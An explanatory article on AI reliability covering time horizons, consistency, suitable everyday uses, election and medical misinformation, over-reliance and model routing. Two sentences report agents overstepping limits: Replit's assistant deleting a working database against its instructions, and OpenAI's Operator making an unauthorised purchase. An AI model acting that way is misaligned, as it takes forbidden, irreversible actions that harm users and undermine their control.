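Ord withdrew the constant-risk assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, that allows the risk to change over time. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a lower k means that the risk falls. k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the risk per minute falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

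Of two models with the same 50 percent horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. That matters to anyone who needs 90 or 99 percent reliability, because models reach those success rates only on short tasks. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for GPT-5, whose horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The constant-risk curve goes through the 50 percent figure only, and the other two go through both.

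| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Log-logistic, METR's choice | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 29 seconds |

GPT-5 therefore seems to be right nine times in ten only on tasks about a fifteenth as long as those it completes half the time. The curves diverge above 90 percent. Ord reports a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's, and concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

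The figure of 8 or 9 minutes is also less precise than it looks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, task length is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

Zhao disputes that the curves show a falling risk within a task. Suppose half of all tasks never go wrong and the other half fail with 50 percent probability in each hour. Overall, 25 percent of attempts fail in the first hour. Only about 17 percent of the remaining attempts fail in the second, because a larger share of them are at tasks that never go wrong. The risk seems to fall even though it stays constant for each task. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can arise this way, and that the same curve is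 compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao notes that METR's runs of a task all end the same way 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if they were independent. Much of what looks like bad luck therefore comes from tasks that a given model nearly always fails. Zhao describes another analysis that corrected for this and found a k above 1, meaning that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. That analysis assumes the first steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one, but Zhao's own experiments found otherwise. It is still unclear whether models become more or less likely to fail as they go.

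### METR's latest task lengths

Horizons have grown rapidly since GPT-5. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the 90 percent horizon is still about a fifteenth of the 50 percent one, Opus 4.6 would complete tasks of about 48 minutes nine times in ten, but the confidence interval alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 20 minutes to more than 4 hours.

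The human task times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

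METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities in AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving where a computer can check the result but did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

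Work inside companies may be much harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, extrapolated from METR's results, with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam's ratios imply an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. The gap is still too large to ignore, and it fits METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks. Everyday requests are often messy too, so a horizon of several hours on software tasks doesn't show that a model can plan a holiday with nobody checking.

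### What an average hides

A system with 90 percent accuracy may always fail the same tenth of its tasks, or it may fail each task one time in ten. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the first system is more consistent by Rabanser and colleagues' measure, and only the second can succeed at a failed task by trying again.

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails any task one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
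| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks that succeed five times in a row | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks done if the user retries each visible failure once | 90% | 99% |

Which system is better depends on whether the user can see the failures. If a program crashes, the user can run the request again, which gets past most random failures. A plausible but wrong date gives the user no reason to try again. The consistent system is safer in that case, because five good results in a row from a system that fails at random don't show that the sixth will be good.

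Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by giving 15 models the same tasks five times. They used GAIA's 165 assistant tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench in which a model handles airline customer service requests. They left out another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. Even with random word choice turned off where the settings allowed it, models that could solve a task often failed it in some of the runs. Testing each task only five times also overstates consistency. A model with a true consistency of 0.64 would score 0.71 on average, because it would sometimes succeed five times in a row by chance.

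Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Repeated failure may also contribute, since a model that fails every attempt is perfectly consistent. The researchers see this on GAIA's harder tasks, where low accuracy seems to have raised some models' consistency. A small model's high consistency is therefore useful only together with its accuracy.

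Calibration and robustness generally improved with model size. To measure calibration, the researchers asked each model after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, then grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. If a model says it is 90 percent confident but is right only 55 percent of the time, a user who believes it and applies the break-even rule will accept a possible loss of up to nine times the benefit, when the limit should be 1.2 times.

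Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, but on GAIA they hadn't become much better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A phone that passes difficult questions to a larger model depends on that ability.

To test robustness, the researchers reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time and changed details such as date formats. Most models handled the broken tools and new formats well. Rewording caused more errors, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead a model to run an entirely different search. If smaller models are more sensitive to wording, a phone user may get a wrong answer to a question that the same model answered correctly when someone else phrased it differently.

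### Do the results apply to phone models?

All 15 models are commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and run in data centres. The small ones include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose makers don't publish their sizes. "Smaller" here means a cheaper hosted model, and none of the 15 has been compressed as heavily as a phone requires. The study is therefore weak evidence about phone-class models, though its calibration findings agree with the AA-Omniscience results, in which most phone-class models had a high rate of wrong guesses.

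Phones may answer more consistently than servers. Some of the remaining variation in the study probably arose because servers process each request together with others, and the changing number of requests can slightly alter the calculations. A phone usually processes one request at a time. If its software also always picks the most likely token, the same prompt should produce the same answer nearly every time. That answer can still be wrong, and a small change in the prompt's wording can still change it.

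Rabanser and colleagues list further limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks and ran each with only one program connecting the model to its tools. An AI model judged how harmful the failures were. Other researchers might choose different measures. Turning down the models' randomness may have made them look more reliable than they are in normal use.

### Would a good enough model make all this unnecessary?

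Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable, so developers have reason to work on reliability as well as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy alone would be enough only if it made models perfectly accurate, and therefore perfectly consistent, which current models are far from being on realistic tasks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, though. For a given accuracy a, the lowest possible consistency is (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60 percent, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can therefore still be quite inconsistent, but one that is right 99 percent of the time hardly can. A short request that a model nearly always gets right needs no separate test of consistency, but a hundred-step task does, because a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time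 is still more likely to fail the task than to complete it.

Consistency also isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for birthday present ideas a second time wants different ones, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that such uses call for different priorities.

A model that is usually right can still do serious damage when it fails. Replit's programming assistant, for example, deleted a company's working database even though its instructions forbade this.

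## Which everyday uses suit a model that is right nine times in ten?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, says AI helps at work despite its errors if checking the output is faster than doing the work yourself. In remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, Narayanan gives the example of finding a product that matches a set of specifications. The search might take an hour, but confirming that one product fits takes a minute. He adds that errors don't matter in some uses, such as suggesting or critiquing ideas.

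The test only works if somebody checks the answer before it has any effect. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue that a system that acts alone must be more reliable than one that assists a person. A bill-paying model would easily pass the speed test, because reading the amount on a bill takes seconds, but it could still send the wrong amount if it pays before anyone looks.

The break-even rule compares the benefit of a right answer with the loss from a wrong one. Four properties of a use determine how large that loss is and whether a check can prevent it:

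- how much an error costs
- whether the user would notice it
- how long checking takes
- whether the user can undo the result

The table applies these properties to ten common uses. The verdicts are judgements informed by the test results for small models. "90%" means that nine results in ten are good enough to use.

| Use | Is 90% enough? | Will a small model do? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
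| Rewording a message | Yes | Usually | The writer knows what it should say and can reread it before sending. |
| Brainstorming | Yes | Yes | A bad idea takes a second to ignore. |
| Dictation | Yes, if it means 90% of messages | Yes | The speaker can correct errors, but has to reread the text to find them. |
| Translating a menu | Yes, except for allergies | Probably | The diner can't see an error, but it usually means only an unexpected dish. |
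| Finding a half-remembered title | Yes | For well-known titles | A quick search confirms the answer, but small models know few obscure titles. |
| Summarising one's own document | Yes, for deciding what to read | Often, if the document is short | The original is at hand, but a summary gives no sign of what it omits. |
| Opening hours | Usually | Only with a web search | An error costs a wasted trip, and the hours may have changed last week. |
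| Medicine doses | No | No | A wrong dose can do permanent harm, and the leaflet is a better source. |
| Voting rules | No | No | The voter may discover the error after the deadline. |
| Paying a bill | Only if a person approves each payment | For filling in the form | Money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. |

Whether nine in ten is accurate enough depends on the unit being counted, such as words or whole messages. If a dictation model gets 90 percent of words right, a 200-word message contains 20 errors, and correcting them may take longer than typing the message.

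The same task can also be safe for one person and risky for another. Someone who translates an email into a language they speak will notice a wrong word, while someone who can't read the language has to trust the model. A summary is also safer for the person who wrote the original report than for someone who will never open it.

Finding a half-remembered film title fits Narayanan's test well, because recognising the right film is much easier than recalling it. Even a model that is right one time in five may be worth using, since each wrong guess wastes perhaps half a minute. A phone-class model's poor memory for facts is a nuisance here, but it would be dangerous for a question about a medicine.

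Paying a bill needs the most care, because the model acts as well as answers. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on airline customer service, checking whether they made unauthorised changes, charged the right amounts, verified customers' identities and resisted attempts to get around the rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for all the models, though the newest ones broke the rules much less often. It is sensible to let the model fill in the payee, amount and date and have the person approve the payment, but the model must not be able to skip the approval step. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, once made an unauthorised purchase without asking the user to confirm it.

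### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, owners of the latest iPhones could have Apple's software summarize their notifications. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a 3-billion-parameter model running on the phone. Summarizing notifications looks ideal for a small model, because the text is short and contains all the facts.

Some readers of BBC news alerts received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Another summary turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested".

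Readers had little chance of noticing the errors. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* explains that the summaries seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps, and that the false headlines appeared next to their logos. Opening the article would have revealed the error in seconds, but people read summaries so that they don't have to open every article. The error also hurt the BBC, because the false report went out under its name.

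The BBC complained to Apple in December. In January Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary, but critics said this wasn't enough. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. It kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics.

Silicon Republic reported that Apple planned to bring back the news summaries with a warning that the feature was still in testing and could make mistakes. The summaries would be in italics, and users could turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen. Readers would know that any summary might be wrong, but they would have to open the article to check, and someone who opens every article gains nothing from the summaries.

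Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to hold back its news summaries until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No language model can meet that standard, but 90 percent accuracy is too low. A headline is already a summary, so shortening it further saves a reader only a second or two, and even a small harm from errors outweighs that. If five million phones each showed ten news summaries a day and only one in 10,000 was false, people would still see 5,000 false headlines a day.

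### Voting deadlines

A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's error can't undo the mistake, and may not learn of it until polling day. Chatbots often get questions about deadlines because many people now use them as search engines. A Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them.

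Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a US nonprofit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the test is more realistic than the audit of AI Overviews, which used deliberately hard trivia. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

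In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the services' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, so the services were right close to nine times in ten. But 5.9 percent of all answers, or about one in 17, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. That is far too many when such a mistake can keep someone from voting.

Error rates also varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to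 Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, 32 percent of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the English attempts.

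Innovating for the Public Good's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, but another test had a similar result. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, rated 29 percent of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. About 12 percent of all answers were inaccurate or outdated, and ISD judged that all of these could mislead a voter.

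A third study, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, found more progress when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in the autumn of 2025 and again in early 2026. CyberScoop reports that both had an error rate of zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Google's improvement may come partly from answering less, because from about 2 February it often replaced its written summaries with lists of links, especially for election questions. Despite ChatGPT's accuracy, 88.9 percent of its lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete, and a voter is unlikely to notice a missing name.

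Voting rules fail Narayanan's test in any case, because a voter who opens the state's election website to check a chatbot's answer no longer needs the chatbot. A chatbot could still help by directing people to the right page, but the ones in this study pointed to official state sites less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that OpenAI has instead tried to improve the source, announcing that ChatGPT would use live data on registration, polling places and deadlines from Democracy Works, a voting information organisation.

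All these services run large models in data centres. A phone-class model with no connection could easily give the deadlines from an earlier election.

### Medical advice, with a person in the loop

Medical questions are also common. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who had, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A wrong answer does harm only if the person acts on it, so testing the model alone doesn't show how good people's decisions will be.

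Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested the decisions themselves with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. The experiment, in March 2024, went like this:

1. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care.
2. The participant chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home.
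3. The participant saw advice on the same case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app.
4. The participant chose again.

Advice from the Ada app raised people's accuracy from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70 percent, so its advice closed about two thirds of the gap between its users' initial accuracy and its own. ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall, with accuracy at 54.8 percent before it and 54.2 percent after.

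Although the average for ChatGPT did not change, more people recognised emergencies after reading its advice (91 percent, up from 68) and fewer recognised cases they could treat at home (8 percent, down from 16). The emergency figures fit a group of only 22 people, and the rise could be due to chance. The fall in recognition of home-treatable cases is statistically clear. Of the people who changed their minds after reading the advice, nearly four in five chose more urgent care.

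Whether this is a bad result depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An unnecessary doctor's appointment wastes an afternoon and some public money, while a missed emergency can kill. Both errors count equally towards accuracy, so a tool could make people safer without changing accuracy.

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed right and wrong advice, but these figures are inconsistent. They imply that at least 52 people in the ChatGPT group switched between right and wrong decisions, although only 50 changed their decision at all. The participants also saw finished answers instead of chatting with ChatGPT themselves. In real use, a person can leave out an important symptom or ask a leading question, which adds chances for error.

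ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, often seems to make the more dangerous error of underestimating how urgently a patient needs care. Researchers tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or insurance, and compared its advice with the judgement of three doctors. According to *CARE-Bench*, it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases suited to home treatment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes, but that in one asthma case it described early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

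This study tested the tool without any patients, so it can't show how many people would have followed the bad advice. But patients would have trouble catching such an error because, as *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out, people without medical training have little independent basis for checking a recommendation. Advice about an unfamiliar pain is therefore much harder to judge than a reworded email, which the user can check at a glance.

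A chatbot's advice can still affect a patient's treatment after they see a doctor. In an experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot that was cautious about medication were less likely to leave their appointment with a prescription and more likely to have diagnostic tests. This could be good or bad for the patients. The study also found that other chatbots give different advice. GPT-4o, for example, recommended medicines without caution more than half the time. The choice of chatbot may therefore affect what treatment someone gets.

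An answer about a dose is easier to check than one about symptoms, because the user can read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. But a user who can do that has little reason to ask the phone's model first.

### Do people check?

People are less careful about AI errors in practice than their stated concerns suggest. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its answers.

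*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who used AI to turn their articles into video scripts. The AI made up phrases in some of the scripts, and the journalists, including professionals, filmed the videos without correcting these phrases. They had the expertise to spot the errors and only needed to read the scripts carefully. Even a use that looks safe by all four properties can therefore go wrong if the person doesn't pay attention.

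Experiments find that people can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not very well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering questions on which the AI had low confidence adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points, while wrong ones didn't lower it, probably because most people would have got such hard questions wrong anyway. Wrong suggestions can lower accuracy more on questions that people usually answer correctly.

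Fluent wording seems to make people trust an answer more, though fluent answers can be false. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people, one of whom said that ChatGPT's direct, personal replies created trust, as if a real person were talking. Others trusted it less when its replies were generic. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which people accepted highly fluent AI text without checking it in detail, and warns that the same could happen when people speak and software writes. A dictation model that turns rambling speech into polished sentences can change the meaning in ways that are harder to notice than the gibberish an older system typed.

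According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations of an AI's answers can make people rely on it too much, and they reduce this over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is nearly the same condition as Narayanan's, so a quick check is more worthwhile and also more likely to happen. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. A person could do this without special software, for example by estimating the total of a bill before asking a model to add it up.

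### Could 99 percent be more dangerous than 90?

Someone who never checks answers is better off with a more accurate model, because they will act on one wrong answer in a hundred instead of ten. The more accurate model can do more harm only if it changes how people behave. Suppose a user catches 80 percent of the errors of a model that is 90 percent accurate, but stops checking when the model is 99 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 errors get past the user with the weaker model and 10 with the better one, so the better model still does less harm. The better model would do more harm if the user would have caught more than 90 percent of the weaker model's errors, or if the user trusts the better model with more important decisions, so that each error does more than twice as much harm.

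Research on automation gives some reason to worry. Studies cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people watching for a signal miss it more often the rarer it is and the longer they watch. Other studies the paper cites found that operators check a machine less as its failure rate falls.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed 55 percent of the events it failed to report, and they nearly always followed its wrong instructions. This shows that a reliable aid can be worse than none for people who would have done the job well themselves, but not that an aid that is right 99 percent of the time is worse than one that is right 90 percent of the time.

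However, people often don't check less accurate tools either. The same paper cites reviews that found systems with 80 to 90 percent accuracy already introduce new errors because people rely on them too much. The journalists left obvious mistakes in their scripts, and people in the experiment on hard questions usually accepted wrong suggestions from a model that was right on only 46 of 122 questions. If people catch few errors at 90 percent accuracy, a more accurate model can't make them much less careful, and a tenfold drop in errors is a clear gain.

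For most of the ten uses, a 99 percent model is therefore probably safer than a 90 percent one, even for an inattentive user. Paying bills without careful approval is a likely exception. Someone who pays ten bills a month with a 90 percent model will see about one error in the first month and learn to read every confirmation. With a 99 percent model, the first error comes after ten months on average. By then the user may be approving payments without reading them and may have let the model handle the rent.

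## Can a device tell when to pass a question to a larger model?

A phone can answer easy questions itself and pass the rest to a larger model in a data centre, which gives the user some of the larger model's accuracy at a lower price. This only works if the phone's software can predict which questions the small model will get wrong.

Developers use two main designs. A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it has to predict success from the question alone. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the software escalates the question to a larger model if confidence in that answer is too low. This gives the software an answer to judge, but the user waits for two models whenever it escalates. A 200-word answer from the two-valued Bonsai 27B takes about 25 seconds on an iPhone, and that time is wasted if the software rejects the answer.

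### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

Language-model cascades became well known through *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). In one test, models judged from financial headlines which way the price of gold was moving. A small scoring model, trained on headlines with known answers, rated each answer from 0 to 1. The cheap model GPT-J answered first, and the software accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise a second cheap model tried, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 answered the rest. This cost 80 percent less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5 percent more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. The paper's best saving, 98 percent at GPT-4's level of accuracy, came from the same headlines. But the task has only four possible answers, and a phone gets far more varied requests.

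*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The router estimates the chance that the stronger model would win such a comparison, and sends it the question if that chance is above a threshold. On 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half of the quality gap between the small model Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 while sending 13 percent of the questions to GPT-4. Choosing questions at random required sending 49 percent to get the same result. The largest saving the paper reports, a factor of 3.66, is the ratio of these two percentages, so it compares the router with random choice, not with using GPT-4 for every question.

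### Four signs that an answer may be wrong

| Signal | What the software does | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Checks how strongly the model favoured the tokens it wrote | Almost none |
| Agreement | Asks the question several times and compares the answers | Several more answers |
| Trained classifier | Scores the question and answer with a separate small model | Little per answer, but it needs training examples |
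| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | A few tokens |

A small model's token probabilities can help a device decide which questions to pass on, but only for some tasks. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. On multiple-choice questions, they passed the larger model the half where the small model's top two options had the closest probabilities. Compared with passing on a random half, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.6 points in sorting texts by topic and by 1.4 to 4.7 points in reading comprehension.

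On exam questions that test knowledge and reasoning, where a phone most needs help, the confidence test based on token probabilities clearly beat random choice for only one of the three pairs of models, and by just 1.1 points. The small models were often confident in their wrong answers. A perfect choice of which questions to escalate would have raised accuracy to between 33 and 36 percent, compared with 20 to 25 percent for the confidence test, so the test missed many useful escalations.

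Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that chose option D with apparently complete certainty, then answered D, A, B, D and C in five further attempts. Because these answers disagreed, the software passed the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which correctly chose B. Across all the tests, passing on questions in this way raised accuracy by 22 points on average when the larger model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but by only 6.8 points when it came from the same family as the small one.

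Mudgal concludes that token probabilities are useless in models this small, because in 91 percent of cases they were near certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. The measurement may be faulty, because it is hard to reconcile with the example. A model that was really 99.9 percent certain of D would have answered D almost every time. The tests also had only 20 to 50 questions each, and one small model scored 5 percent on questions with four options, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The software probably failed to read many of that model's answers, which would exaggerate the gains from passing questions to a larger model.

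Checking whether answers agree also fails to catch errors that a model repeats. Gemma 3 1B usually gave the same wrong answer each time, and escalating questions to a larger model did not improve accuracy. Generating several answers is also slow on a phone and drains its battery. Five 200-word answers from the two-valued Bonsai would take about two minutes and 2 percent of an iPhone's battery.

Somewhat larger models seem to have more useful token probabilities. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine confidence scores on a pool of eight models, the smallest with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, cascades of two models were 6.2 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. On these questions, plain token probabilities did about as well as trained classifiers. Adding a third model brought almost no further gain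 on any test.

Part of that gain comes from mixing models. If a budget falls between the prices of two models, someone limited to one model can afford only the cheaper one, so even escalating some questions at random would be an improvement. Bouchard also shows that a confidence score can be good at detecting errors and still be a poor guide to escalation. If low confidence mostly marks questions that both models get wrong, escalating them adds cost but corrects few answers.

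A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but there is less evidence that it works. Rabanser and colleagues found that even large hosted models haven't become much better at predicting which assistant tasks they will fail. Small models tend to be less well calibrated than large ones.

None of these signals directly gives a developer the number of wrong answers to expect. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, set the threshold from a chosen error limit instead:

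1. Ask the small model a set of questions with known answers, 16 times each, and record how often it gives the right one.
2. Choose a cut-off that the right answer reaches on, say, 97.5 percent of these questions.
3. For each new question, draw 16 answers and keep every option that comes up often enough to reach the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, accept it. Otherwise, escalate.

If developers calibrate both models this way, the system should accept wrong answers to no more than 5 percent of questions. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so the researchers tested it only on multiple-choice questions. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, but phone owners have no reason to limit themselves to similar questions.

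### A hundred questions

Suppose a phone model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a confidence test sends 30 of the 100 to a larger model. The phone model got 20 of those 30 wrong and 10 right, so 65 of the 70 answers that stay on the phone are right. If the larger model answers 85 percent of its 30 questions correctly, it adds 25.5 right answers on average, for an overall accuracy of 90.5 percent.

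The user cannot tell the five wrong answers from the 65 right ones, because the small model was confident in all of them. The larger model adds another 4.5 errors.

Thirty short answers from GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 35 cents, and wear on the phone's battery adds about 5 cents. Sending all 100 questions to Astra would cost $1.16, so the cascade saves about 65 percent. Compared with using the phone alone, each additional right answer costs just over 2 cents. But if the larger model is GPT-6 Luna, all 100 answers cost 1.5 cents, and keeping questions on the phone saves no money.

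The result depends heavily on how good the test is. On Yona and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test in this example scores about 0.83, near the top of the published range for factual questions (0.70 to 0.85). The table keeps the number of escalated questions at 30 and the larger model's accuracy at 85 percent, and changes only the test:

| Confidence test | Wrong answers escalated | Wrong answers left on the phone | Overall accuracy |
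| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice (0.50) | 7.5 | 17.5 | 78% |
| Weaker test (0.70) | 15 | 10 | 85.5% |
| Test in the example (0.83) | 20 | 5 | 90.5% |
| Perfect test (1.00) | 25 | 0 | 95.5% |

If the test is at the lower end of the published range, the phone confidently gives twice as many wrong answers instead of passing those questions to the larger model. In practice, the larger model would probably be somewhat more accurate when the test is weak, because more of the questions it receives would be easy.

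### Do routers beat a coin toss?

Routers that see only the question seem to have reached a limit. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks. The five best differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best setups were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. A simple method that finds similar past questions and chooses the model that did best on them came within 0.1 points of the top average. Giving eight routers ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training added 1.24 points.

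Some of the gap between existing routers and a perfect one could be luck, since a perfect router gets credit whenever any model guesses correctly. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by giving each model ten attempts and counting the majority result, and about 93 percent of the gap remained. They think routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which model will get a particular question right. They suggest giving routers part of a model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

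*LLMRouterBench* (2026) covered 33 models and found similar results. According to figures collected in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), choosing a model at random gave an average score of 48.8, the best single model scored 68.0, the best router scored 71.9, and a perfect choice of model scored 91.6.

Commercial routers do worse than a simple random rule. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions. It compared each router with a program that picked Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 at random, in proportions that matched the router's cost. No router beat the random program, and the worst was 10.5 points behind. Many of the routers sent questions to models that cost more than equally accurate alternatives, and none was much more likely to send harder questions to stronger models.

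Wang and colleagues found that passing moderately hard questions to the stronger model raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than passing it the hardest fifth, because both models fail most of the hardest ones. Their router, which does respond to difficulty, also failed to beat the random rule. They explain that a router can add little when the two models are well chosen.

All the models in the commercial test run in data centres, and even the cheaper of the two that the random rule chooses between is strong. A model small enough to run on a phone is much weaker than a frontier model, particularly at recalling facts, so choosing the right questions to escalate could matter more on a phone. The test still shows that a router's developer should have to show that it beats random choice at the same cost.

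### The simulation in *Intelligence per Watt*

Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated what routing could save on a large scale. They simulated 80.2 million queries over 24 hours, divided between four local models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on a Mac and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. The local models could handle 80.7 percent of the queries. The savings are relative to sending every query to Qwen3-235B:

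| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
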